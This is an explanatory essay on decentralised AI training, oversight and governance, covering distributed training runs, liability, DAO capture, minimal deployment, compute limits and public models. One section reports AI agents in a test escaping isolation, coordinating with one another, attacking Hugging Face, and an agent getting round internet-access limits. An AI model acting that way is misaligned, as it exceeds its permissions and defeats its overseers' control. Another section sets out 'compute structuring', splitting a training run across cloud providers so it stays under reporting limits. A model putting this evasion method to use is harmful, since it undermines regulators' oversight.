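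Pluralis-8B is smaller but closer to the ideal of a model that ordinary people build together. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the network was still 63% as efficient as a data centre.

Models trained over the internet are far behind the frontier. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest of them had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest frontier models. INTELLECT-1, which was trained over the internet, scored about 98 on Epoch's capabilities index, and the leading American models scored at least 155 the following May.

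The computing power used to train models over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, models trained over the internet would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks slow connections can probably be overcome, but doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could at its peak have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about 100 days. A network that attracted the roughly $30 billion invested in Bitcoin's machines could train a frontier model today.

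Lack of money is a serious obstacle. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in total. The Colossus 2 data centre alone will have cost about 400 times as much. Prime Intellect itself went back to a central cluster for its larger INTELLECT-3 model.

### Oversight that relies on large data centres

Many plans for regulating AI depend on training being concentrated in large data centres. Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that computing is a useful point of control because the data centres that train leading models are easy to detect and belong to a few organisations. Regulators can notice a building that uses as much electricity as a city, but they would struggle to find a model being trained on a thousand rented machines in forty countries.

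A developer could use low-communication training to hide a large run. Suppose a law required developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁵ operations, and a developer wanted to use 4 × 10²⁵. It could rent machines from five cloud companies, each of which would see only 8 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer would still be breaking the law, but no single cloud company would know. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring", which resembles splitting bank deposits to keep each one below a reporting limit.

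Cloud companies might detect the split by monitoring how much data their customers' machines exchange, and with which other machines, but they would have to share that information with one another. Infrequent exchanges would also be harder to detect. INTELLECT-1's machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to avoid detection could wait longer between updates. Kryś and colleagues recommend stricter checks on cloud customers, monitoring of workloads and controls built into chips, but say that work on the first two is moving too slowly.

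Controls on chip sales should remain useful, because the new methods change where the chips can be but don't reduce the number needed. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's advanced chips, whose sale a government can restrict. Such controls would do much less to limit a network of graphics cards that people already own.

Kryś and colleagues don't say whether decentralised training is good or bad on balance. It could give people an alternative to the large companies, and could keep powerful open models available if companies such as Meta stopped publishing theirs. It could also use data that owners won't hand to an AI company, such as car sensor readings or private conversations, and so produce models that better suit local needs. Countries could train a model together without sending their citizens' data abroad. Kryś and colleagues want governments to assess the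 marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues propose for open models, and think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve.

They also expect the large companies to adopt any method that works. The techniques that let volunteers pool their computers also let these companies combine data centres when no single place has enough electricity, so progress in this field may strengthen the companies it was supposed to challenge.

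### Who could answer for the system?

AI designs that run on scattered machines differ greatly in who could notice harm, pay for it, correct it and stop it. Because the law varies by country, the liability column shows whom a victim could realistically pursue.

| Design | Who can notice harm? | Who is liable? | Who can correct it? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company with many data centres | Its staff, customers and victims | The company | The company, for everyone | The company |
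| Open-weight model on many hosts | Each host, for its own copy, and victims | The host or user, and perhaps the developer | The developer can publish a fix, but each host decides whether to install it | Each host, for its own copy |
| Volunteer network with a coordinator | The coordinator, participants and victims | Unclear, but the coordinator is the easiest to find | The coordinator, while participants use its software | The coordinator, or enough participants |
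| Network with no coordinator | Participants and victims | Perhaps nobody a court can identify | Participants who agree on new software | Only enough participants acting together |

Existing volunteer networks check for technical faults much more than for danger. Covenant-72B used a program called a validator to test whether a sample of participants' contributions improved the model's predictions, and to help choose which ones to use. The validator could reject useless contributions and catch participants who copied others' work. But it might also accept a contribution that made the model better at designing pathogens, since that could improve its predictions too.

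Holding participants liable gets harder as their number grows. Suppose a court found that a model trained on 330 people's machines had caused $50 million of damage. An equal share would be about $150,000, and few people would lend a gaming computer to a project at that risk. The victims would also have to find all 330 people, some of them anonymous and living abroad. It would make more sense to hold liable whoever has real power over the system, such as the coordinator who admits participants or the company that offers the finished model to the public. Victims would then have someone to sue in the first three designs, but perhaps not in the last.

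Pluralis-8B had a coordinator with considerable power. One component, the Authorizer, controlled which machines could join and assigned their work. Pluralis also ran the services that monitored the run and saved its progress. Avraham and colleagues state that no single party ever possesses the full weights, but whether that holds depends on who can open the saved copies.

Seizing a few participants' machines would not have stopped the run. In smaller tests, Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines joined the averaging, and that it recovered fully once the system dropped the failed ones. Closing the Authorizer would probably have worked better, because it would have kept new machines from joining. About 15 machines left each day, so the run would have shrunk quickly.

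A network with no coordinator would lack this weak point. Kryś and colleagues warn that people might be able to train and run models on such a network with nobody accountable and no obvious place to intervene. They found in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised, though some developers were aiming for that. People in the field call the danger the "no off-switch" problem and have not solved it.

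Stopping the training also does nothing about a finished model such as Covenant-72B, whose weights are already public.

### Do decentralised networks stay decentralised?

Some blockchain projects are run by decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote on proposals and whose software carries out many of the results automatically. Members usually get one vote per token, so they can buy more votes. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025), a review of how DAOs work in practice, cites a study of 342 DAOs by Cong and colleagues. In that study, voters who each had more than 5% of the votes on a proposal together held 76.2% of the voting power. Average turnout was about 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary companies.

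Low turnout makes it cheaper to take control. If the owners of 6.3% of the tokens vote, the owners of 3.2% can decide the result. In 2024 a trader known as Humpy bought enough votes in Compound, a lending service, to pass a proposal that directed some of its reserves to a vault the trader controlled. In 7.54% of 872 DAOs that Kitzler and colleagues examined, the people who had built or managed the project already had enough votes on average to decide the outcome by themselves.

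Anonymity makes these problems worse, because voters can hide that they are working together or stand to profit from a proposal. AI agents could raise turnout by voting on behalf of members who otherwise wouldn't, but Balietti and colleagues warn that members might then have little control over what is done in their name. But DAOs record many of their decisions publicly, so outsiders can measure how concentrated the votes are, which they can rarely do for decisions inside a private AI company.

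Most of this evidence comes from financial projects, and an AI network could adopt other voting rules, but Bittensor has a similar problem. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* states that one foundation operates the machines that confirm its transactions, and that only a small group called the Triumvirate can upgrade the blockchain. One of Bittensor's founders has published a plan to decentralise the network fully by about December 2027.

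In April 2026, a month after reporting on Covenant-72B, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of the network and called it "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare also alleged that Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant AI's part of the network, which Steeves said he had no power to do (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*). The Blockworks filing supports the broader complaint that a few people still control the network, though it doesn't settle the dispute over payments.

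When a few people control an AI network that appears decentralised, a government may at least find somebody able to stop it. But those people may deny having that power, and users who believe the network belongs to everyone are less likely to demand checks on it.

### What happened at Hugging Face

A central operator may still fail to use the control it has over its system. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found only on 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been putting through a security test, and it then moved to contain them.

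METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had built the agents and was running the test, so it was in a far better position to intervene than anyone else. But it did not learn what its agents had done until nine days after the attack began, four days after the victim disclosed the attack.

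OpenAI's response shows what a central operator can do once it knows about a problem. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got round limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

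A network with no coordinator could not have done this so quickly, because its members would have had to agree first. But OpenAI chose what to pause and for how long, saying it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A company under more financial pressure, or with less cautious managers, could have seen the same evidence and continued training.

### What a stop button needs

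Suppose 100 separate hosts each run a copy of a harmful model, and each has an independent 95% chance of switching off its copy when warned. On average, 95 hosts would do so, but the chance that all 100 would is only 0.6%. If one company instead ran all 100 copies and had a 90% chance of acting on the warning, there would be a 90% chance that every copy stopped and a 10% chance that none did.

If each copy does a small amount of harm, the independent hosts are better, since they leave 5 copies running on average and the company leaves 10. If a single copy could help someone start a pandemic, the company is far safer. These numbers are invented, and the most important one is the company's 90% chance of stopping its copies. That chance would be lower if stopping cost the company billions of dollars and nobody could make it stop, and higher if a regulator or court could learn of the danger and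 order it to act.

A central stop button therefore protects the public only if the operator has technical control of the system and answers to someone else. The developer of an open-weight model lacks that control, even if a government orders it to shut the model down. A company that controls every copy can switch them all off, but if it answers to nobody, the public can't make it do so. Hugging Face could announce that it had been attacked, but it had no say in whether OpenAI's agents kept running.

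## Would using less AI, or smaller AI, serve the public better?

Minimal deployment means using AI only where people need it, in the smallest and least autonomous form that does the job. Its attraction is that people who rely less on powerful AI have less need for someone who can stop it. Its supporters range from engineers who want to save electricity to people who fear human extinction, and they want quite different things. The table separates four proposals.

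| Proposal | Dependence it would reduce | Dependence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| No AI where a simpler method works | On any AI supplier, for that task | On ordinary software companies |
| Small specialised models | On a remote service, if users run the model themselves | On chipmakers, and usually on whoever trained the original model |
| Tools without autonomy | On AI to make decisions | On the tool's provider, which may be one of the largest companies |
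| A halt before AI is general, autonomous and highly capable all at once | On future systems that could replace people wholesale | On today's companies and models, and on whoever enforces the halt |

### Illich and decomputing

Much of this thinking goes back to *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) by the social critic Ivan Illich. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) summarises his distinction between industrial tools, which make people dependent, and convivial tools, which increase people's autonomy and stay under their control. A bicycle is convivial because most riders can learn to mend one.

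Illich also described "radical monopoly", in which one type of product dominates, whichever brand people buy. Cars are his best-known example. In a city that has spread out to suit drivers, people who would rather walk cannot get to work on foot, however many carmakers compete. AI could become a radical monopoly in the same way. If a benefits office closes its counter and phone line because most claimants use a chatbot, the other claimants have to use AI too, even if five companies bid for the contract each year. Keeping a staffed counter would help them more than adding another bidder.

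Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths, University of London, proposes an alternative called "decomputing", which he defines in *Public policymaking* as a strategy of depending less on computing at scale, involving affected communities as much as possible, and accepting that calculation cannot replace judgement. He wants people's councils and popular assemblies to redistribute power. His September 2026 preprint, *Beyond AI*, adds "deautomatisation" to the programme and compares it to the Luddites' call to put down "all machinery hurtful to the Commonality".

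Many governments want to build their own AI infrastructure so that they no longer depend on American suppliers. In *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum*, McQuillan (2026) argues that this push for digital sovereignty leaves the underlying forces in place and helps what he calls technofascism. Berliner Gazette's *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover* makes a similar point about the European Union, where far-right parties readily support plans for technological sovereignty.

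McQuillan is right that a change of owner does not change what a data centre consumes. He cites West London, where the Greater London Authority had to halt applications for new housing because data centres were taking up the grid's spare capacity. Public ownership of the data centres would not have shortened the delay. But ownership affects accountability, since voters can remove a government that misuses its computers but not the board of a foreign company. McQuillan's aims of participation and less computing could also conflict if a people's council listened to patients and decided it wanted a large national AI service.

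### Rules, forms and Robodebt

*A Frugal AI Framework for India*, by Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, turns minimal deployment into a procedure for public bodies:

1. Define the task, and ask whether a rule, a guideline or a form would do it.
2. If not, set a required level of performance and choose the smallest model that reaches it with a safety margin.
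3. Test the system in the conditions people will use it in, including slow connections and cheap phones.
4. Record the money and energy spent on each useful result.
5. Keep a way of providing the service without AI.

Ravindran and colleagues think buyers often skip the first step, and so pay for far more capability than the task requires. Sainte-Marie, Simmet and Terrier (2026) make the same complaint about individuals in *How can AI accelerate the green transition?* They argue that nobody needs a language model to generate a recipe or a poem by Victor Hugo when many websites already have it.

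Another advantage of a rule is that the person it affects can read and challenge it. McQuillan argues that AI is too complex for anyone to be sure why a system produced a particular result, and that this leaves people without due process. This objection would apply even to a model that was nearly always right.

But simple rules can also do serious harm. McQuillan lists Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, among the scandals that algorithms have caused. Much of Robodebt was plain arithmetic that spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight and to owe the benefits back. Removing AI would not have helped the claimants, who needed an official to check their payslips before demanding repayment.

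### What small models can do

A narrow system can outperform people and general models at its own task while using far less computing. According to the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the protein model AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4.

Small general models are also improving quickly. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the smallest model able to solve a given difficult technical problem has halved in size every three months. At that rate, a problem that requires a model with 400 billion weights today would require one with 25 billion in a year, small enough to fit on a single data-centre chip. The trend may not last, though, and a model that passes a technical test may still fail at messier work.

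Developers make small models more useful by choosing the training data carefully, distilling larger models, and letting the model look up facts in trusted documents so that it has less to memorise. They can also give the model only the part of a job that needs language. Ravindran and colleagues describe an advice service for farmers in which a decision tree, a fixed series of simple questions, diagnoses a crop disease from soil data, and a small model on a local machine explains the result in conversational Tamil. They report no trial of this design, but it should make mistakes easier to trace, because an expert can find the question that led to a wrong diagnosis. The language model could still garble a correct diagnosis.

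Small models do not end dependence on the large developers. A hospital with its own small model can ignore these developers' prices and terms of service, but its next small model may again be distilled from one of theirs. Hardware can also be expensive, with a single H100 chip costing up to $40,000 in India. Large services are convenient even for people who recommend alternatives. Ravindran and colleagues acknowledge using Anthropic's Claude and Perplexity, another commercial AI service, to help prepare their framework.

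### A council sorts its messages

Suppose a city council receives 100,000 messages a year about potholes, rents and missed rubbish collections, and has to send each one to the right department. It could put a menu on its web form, run a small AI model on its own machine, or pay for a frontier AI service. Each misdirected message costs $5 in staff time. The frontier service costs $15,000 a year to manage, plus 2 cents per message. All the numbers in this example are invented.

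| | Menu on a form | Small local model | Frontier service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the system | $5,000 | $40,000 | $17,000 |
| Messages sent to the right place | 85% | 95% | 97% |
| Yearly cost of correcting mistakes | $75,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | $80,000 | $65,000 | $32,000 |
| What the council depends on | Its own website | An engineer, a machine and published weights | The vendor's prices, terms and reliability |

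The frontier service is the cheapest here, mostly because the council has to pay an engineer to look after the local model. A village with 10,000 messages a year would do best with the menu, which would cost $12,500 in total, compared with $16,700 for the frontier service and $42,500 for a local model.

On these figures, the vendor could also raise its charge from 2 cents to 35 cents per message before a city that depends on it would save money by running its own model. But if five cities shared one local model and split its $40,000 cost, each would pay $33,000 in total, and the vendor could charge only about 3 cents before they would save money by leaving. A shared model could therefore protect the cities from high prices even if they kept using the frontier service. Ravindran and colleagues want India to fund shared datasets, tests and software that any public body can use, which would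 make such alternatives cheaper.

This comparison suits a task where mistakes cost little and are easy to reverse. If a misdirected message could lead to a family losing its home, $5 would understate the harm, and the council would need staff to read urgent messages whichever system it chose.

### Energy per task and in total

The electricity a language model uses depends on its size and on how much text it writes. The model performs about two operations per weight for each token. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second and draws about 700 watts. If it runs at a tenth of its top speed, then:

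energy in joules = 2 × weights in use × tokens × 700 / 10¹⁴

The table applies this to four jobs, converting joules to watt-hours.

| Job | Weights in use | Tokens | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model writes a letter | 8 billion | 500 | 0.016 Wh |
| A large model writes the same letter | 400 billion | 500 | 0.78 Wh |
| A small model reasons at length first | 8 billion | 25,000 | 0.78 Wh |
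| A large model works as an agent | 400 billion | 1 million | 1,560 Wh |

These rough estimates leave out cooling, processing the user's question and making the chips. Boiling a litre of water takes about 100 watt-hours, so even the large model uses very little electricity to write a letter. The agent's job uses as much as boiling 15 litres. The large model uses 50 times as much electricity as the small one to write the letter, but the agent's job uses 2,000 times as much as the large model's letter. Long automated jobs therefore matter more for saving energy than which chatbot writes a letter.

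Real figures for AI's energy use are hard to get because many developers disclose little. Sainte-Marie and colleagues warn that published estimates for a single query apply only to one kind of query on one system. Requesting an image can take several orders of magnitude more energy than a simple request for text.

Totals are easier to estimate. Data centres of all kinds used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025 and could use 3% by 2030, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures cited by Sainte-Marie and colleagues. The IEA expects the increase to equal Japan's current electricity use, according to Prospect's *The case against data centres is growing* (2026). Their share is much higher in some places, such as Ireland, where it was 22% in 2024. But all digital technology together made up 4.4% of France's carbon footprint in 2022, compared with about 30% for transport and 20%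 for food. Using less AI would be a minor part of most countries' climate policy, but it could make a large difference to a town whose grid has no spare capacity.

More efficient AI may not reduce total energy use, because people use more of something when it gets cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect. If the energy per answer falls by 80% and people ask for eight times as many answers, total use rises by 60%. Sainte-Marie and colleagues add that efficiency gains let developers build larger models.

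Ravindran and colleagues propose capping the total resources each publicly funded AI programme may use. O'Neill and colleagues would go further and limit the energy that data centres use, or tax it heavily enough that wasteful applications stop being worthwhile. But a limit could make centralisation worse. If a government auctioned a fixed amount of electricity for AI, the richest developers could outbid everyone else, so the government would have to reserve some for hospitals, universities and small developers.

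### Tools instead of agents

O'Neill and colleagues argue that AI's dangers come partly from the economy in which companies build it. In their view, a company that must keep growing will build AI that serves growth, even when growth harms people or the environment. They call this the economic alignment problem. Alignment usually means making an AI system do what people intend, but a system could follow its owner's instructions perfectly and still work against the public.

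They want AI to practise "satisficing", which means meeting several needs well enough, within limits, instead of pursuing one goal to the extreme. For example, a system told to minimise the cost of a bus network might cut service to remote villages. A transport planner could instead require an hourly bus for every village, affordable fares and a limit on emissions, and accept any timetable that met all three.

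They also favour specialised tools, which people use to solve particular problems, over agents, which make decisions on people's behalf. They cite Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting on it. They would use AI for dangerous or monotonous work and leave teaching, caring and research mostly to people. They compared 417 occupations and found that in 2013 the jobs easiest to automate tended to be the ones people found least satisfying. With estimates from 2023, that link weakens or even reverses.

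A short program can turn a chatbot from a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Aguirre, who also favours tools, admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. People can also hand over decisions without using an agent. Aguirre describes a chief executive whose AI gives such good advice that the executive's role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". A chatbot that never acts on its own still fails Illich's test if one company controls it and people cannot manage without it.

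An economy with less pressure for growth would probably give AI companies fewer reasons to rush. But it would not end military rivalry, and governments have built dangerous weapons without expecting a profit. Some of O'Neill and colleagues' suggestions would also centralise AI further. They propose cooperatives and citizens' assemblies, but they also see a strong argument for nationalising AI development or moving it to an international laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre. They also suggest that AGI might overcome the computing problems that have long counted against central economic planning. Hayek would have replied that faster computers do not help a planner who lacks local knowledge, such as which boats are sailing half-empty.

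### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre's proposal permits many powerful AI systems. It excludes those that combine high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence that matches or exceeds that of the best people. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, AlphaFold is highly capable but narrow, and a chatbot can be general and capable but act only when asked.

His main reason for a halt is the risk of catastrophe. He thinks AGI would soon lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and that people could control it about as well as a fern could control General Motors. Readers who doubt either claim have much less reason to accept a halt, though they might still want small models to save money, or tools to protect jobs.

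To prevent superintelligence, Aguirre proposes limiting the total computing that goes into a model's output to 10²⁷ operations, and the speed at which the model runs to 10²⁰ operations per second. About 100,000 H100 chips at full speed would reach the speed limit, and would take 116 days to reach the total limit. He would also hold developers strictly liable for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Developers who showed that a system was weak, narrow or passive would face ordinary liability.

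Aguirre observed in March 2025 that AI's autonomy lagged behind its other abilities. Sixteen months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A halt now might therefore require companies to withdraw or restrict products they already sell, which they would resist much more strongly than a ban on something nobody had built.

The limits would also weaken with time. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable models followed the same trend, a dangerous system that needed ten times the permitted computing would fit under the limit after about two and a half years. He accepts that governments would probably have to lower the limits or find a better measure of danger.

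A halt would stop companies from competing for a technology that could give the winner enormous power, but the same companies would still own the data centres and the best existing models. Aguirre doubts that open-weight models would do much to change this. He points out that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems, although open alternatives exist. He would prefer public and non-profit developers.

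### What people might lose

The most serious objection to a halt is that it would delay cures and discoveries. Aguirre expects the loss to be surprisingly small, because scientists with good AI tools could achieve most of what people hope AGI will. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of the GPT-4 generation could drive 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth. But he concedes that some cures would take longer, which he considers a real loss.

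More recent evidence suggests that the loss could be larger. Ravindran and colleagues report that OpenAI used about 10,000 cooperating agents for its claimed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The agents worked for 88 hours, and formal checking took another 17. A limit on large autonomous systems might have ruled this out. Ravindran and colleagues also see a lesson in frugality, because about 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, using less than 1% of the agent-hours. That result is encouraging, but it does not show that 100 agents could have solved the main problem.

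Suppose a halt delayed by five years a set of treatments that would save a million lives a year. Five million people would die as a result, or about one in every 1,600 people alive. Someone who counts only present lives should still support the halt if it lowers the risk of AGI killing everyone by more than one in 1,600, or about 0.06 percentage points. People who consider extinction at all likely will think a halt could easily do this. Others will doubt that it would lower the risk at all, since a less careful country might build AGI in the meantime.

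Abstaining from AI could also hurt the poor more than the rich. If public hospitals refused to use a good diagnostic system, only patients who could pay for private care would benefit from it. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues that access to AI should be a protected civil interest and not just a commercial service, because AI draws largely on knowledge that the public produced. It links this right to limits on resources, so that wide access today does not leave future generations worse off.

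McQuillan's examples suggest that poor people may be better off if an institution does not use AI to judge them. He mentions systems that flag disability claims as likely fraud or label pupils as at risk of dropping out. A claimant may still benefit from a chatbot that helps with the form, and a single rule for "AI in welfare" would not distinguish that use from fraud detection.

Competition makes it hard for developers not to build AI and for companies not to use it, since they may lose customers to rivals that automate. Public services have more freedom. A library that keeps its human staff won't go bankrupt if the next town replaces its own, although taxpayers may object to the cost. Schools, courts and councils are therefore the easiest places to try the slower adoption that Leo XIV recommends.

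Countries are in a harder position. Aguirre says that at least China and the United States would each have to decide against building superintelligence. He thinks self-interest could persuade them, since a government that lost control of such a system would lose control of its country. He compares such restraint to armies' decision not to breed cloned soldiers, but admits that the world has a poor record of stopping great powers from developing technologies they strongly want.

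### Who would enforce a limit?

A council can use a menu or a small model without anyone's permission, but a worldwide halt needs powerful enforcers. Aguirre would rely on the concentration of the chip industry, which could let governments enforce the limits through a few companies without inspecting everyone's computers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch advanced AI chips, and TSMC manufactures the great majority of the chips.

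Security features in the chips could help. Aguirre describes features that would make a chip work only in an approved location, connect only to approved chips, or stop unless it regularly received fresh permission. Whoever issued those permissions could shut down a rival or a critic by withholding them. By default, he notes, the company that sells the chips would issue them.

He suggests that several authorities could share the power to give permission. If a chip needed signatures from any three of five authorities, two corrupt ones alone could not approve a forbidden project or block a lawful one. But the scheme depends on a chip industry with few manufacturers. If twenty independent companies in twenty countries could make advanced chips, no single supplier would have so much power over AI developers, and the limits would be far harder to enforce.

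Enforcement would also become more intrusive as chips improved. Aguirre expects the limits to apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and perhaps eventually to single graphics processors. He acknowledges that, within one country, the scheme would look a lot like nationalising computing power, but he considers it much safer than a merger between governments and the companies that own the most powerful models.

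## Can power over AI be spread while safety rules stay central?

A government can set safety rules for AI centrally and still leave its ownership and use spread among many organisations. For instance, it could require developers to submit every highly capable model to a national laboratory, which would test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. Companies, hospitals and cooperatives could then own, adapt and run any model that passed.

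The test has to happen before release and account for how people might modify the model afterwards. The laboratory would therefore need a stricter limit for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released, than for models under structured access.

### What farmers and fishers worked out

The political economist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied resources that many people use and can deplete, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation water. She found communities that had managed such resources without state control or division into private property, some of them for centuries, although many others had failed. The usual expectation had been that users would ruin a shared resource unless one of these was imposed.

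In Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers describes what the lasting communities had in common. The people who used the shared resource made the rules and lived with the results. They watched one another during their ordinary work, as a farmer waiting for water will notice a neighbour who takes too much. They also had several overlapping ways to catch and punish cheating, so one failure did not lead everybody to cheat.

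Farmers in eastern Spain have shared irrigation water under layered rules for close to a thousand years. Local associations divide the water in each canal. When associations disagree, they go to Valencia's water court, which has met outside the cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries. The court upholds the common rules and leaves farmers to run their own canals. Ostrom called such layers "nested enterprises". They are one form of polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities make their own rules within a shared framework.

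AI differs from a fishery or a forest in ways that weaken the comparison. A fish that one crew catches is gone for the others, but a million people can use copies of the same model without wearing it out. Only the chips are scarce in that way. The main danger of AI is harm to outsiders, who may never have used the model and have no part in making its rules. Misuse is also harder to detect. Farmers who share an irrigation system can see a neighbour's open sluice gate, while a training run on rented machines is hard to see. An overfished sea may recover if the crews stop, but a pandemic created with AI's help would continue even after its creator stopped using the model.

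Rule-breakers in AI are also stronger than those in Ostrom's cases. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *The Dignity-Centric Stack*, points out that the cheats in those cases could not overwhelm the whole community, while a large company or an intelligence agency might be able to.

Ostrom argued that cities, regions and countries should cut their carbon emissions without waiting for a global treaty. Partial efforts help with emissions, because if nine of ten equal polluters halve theirs, the total falls by 45%. But if nine of ten countries stop developers from publishing models that can design pathogens, a developer in the tenth can still publish one for the whole world. Ostrom's findings are therefore a much better guide to governing the everyday use of AI than to governing its most dangerous capabilities.

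### Two plans for dividing authority

Chalmers draws roughly the same line. He rejects proposals from groups such as the AI Now Institute to move authority over AI to the communities it affects, because nobody has settled who belongs to which community. The people who attend consultations are often activists, academics and professionals. Small community models would also need somebody to pay for the computers, set technical standards and resolve disputes.

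Belshaw, in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, would, like Hayek, put authority where the relevant knowledge is. Cancer doctors who use an AI tool, for example, learn how it fails. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that rely on a tool its members consider unsafe. Insurers could charge those practices more, and hospitals could refuse to buy the tool. States, or groups of states, would keep responsibility for securing frontier models' weights and setting the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Belshaw calls this "bounded decentralisation".

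But professional bodies have their own interests. One reader of the essay worried that taxi drivers would declare self-driving cars unsafe to keep their jobs. Another reader, replying on the Cosmos Institute site, argued that institutions push back only when the people inside them can survive refusing. A hospital whose records, appointments and prescriptions all run through one supplier's AI will probably accept that supplier's terms, whatever its doctors think.

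Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, give the centre a larger role. They treat the most capable AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. They mean only that these systems now make decisions and coordinate activity on the scale of an institution, and they make no claim about consciousness or legal personhood. Like Madison, they want the powers to check one another.

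One proposal divides the checks into two layers. The distributed layer includes a right for local communities to refuse an AI system, competition among open, public and private models, and expiry dates on any authority that people give to AI. The central layer includes oversight bodies that can demand evidence, legal duties for whoever deploys AI, bans on AI in fields such as criminal sentencing, and public AI infrastructure. The balance between the layers would shift. Governments might centralise for a while when capabilities advance quickly, then hand authority back if the rules began to stifle useful work.

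Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors judge the results by aspiration, which is the room people have to pursue their own aims, and stability, which is a society's ability to absorb shocks without letting anyone dominate. Too much central control produces order with little opportunity, and too little produces what they call "creative chaos". They suggest indicators, such as the number of new start-ups and market concentration, but give no figure at which a government should centralise or decentralise, so two ministers could accept the framework and still disagree about what to do. Calling AI an actor might also help a company blame its software, and the paper leaves the design of liability rules to later work.

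The paper acknowledges that under such a plan, committees could multiply while decisions stall, which it calls "governance theater". To avoid this, the plan's central bodies would have to be small and have strong legal powers.

### A public model from Switzerland

One way to spread control is for the public to pay for a model and then give it away. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus this way in September 2025. Along with the weights, they published the training code and details of the training data, which most developers of open-weight models keep private. The centre granted time on its Alps supercomputer, according to the technical report *Apertus* (2025).

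*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments co-written by developers of Apertus, says that the arrival of Alps, a public supercomputer with 11,000 advanced Nvidia chips, prompted the Apertus project. If each chip counts as roughly one H100, Alps has about 0.2% of the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to Google.

Apertus suits some users whom the large developers serve less well. About 40% of its training text is in languages other than English, including Romansh and Swiss German dialects. The canton of Ticino is using it to translate official documents (Ibrahim, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, 2026). The canton's migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in several languages. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs a copy on its own machines and uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts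 for politicians who have contradicted themselves (EPFL, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026).

By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's user community, knew of at least 70 deployments and over a hundred adapted versions. Singapore's public AI programme made one of these versions for Southeast Asian languages.

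Apertus's weak point is performance. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus extensively, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Version 1.5, from July 2026, is better. In a small test for *Apertus 1.5*, from the Zurich software agency Liip, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the better answer to 6 questions and Apertus to 2, and they tied on 12. But Ibrahim reports that Liip had not yet used Apertus for clients. Apertus still trailed commercial models at keeping to its sources, which Liip considers the most important quality.

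Governments can also waste public money. Lu and colleagues mention a legal chatbot that New York City built for more than $600,000 and shut down because its advice was unreliable. They also warn that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final training run, because of the experiments beforehand. A government that budgeted $10 million for the final run could need up to $40 million in total.

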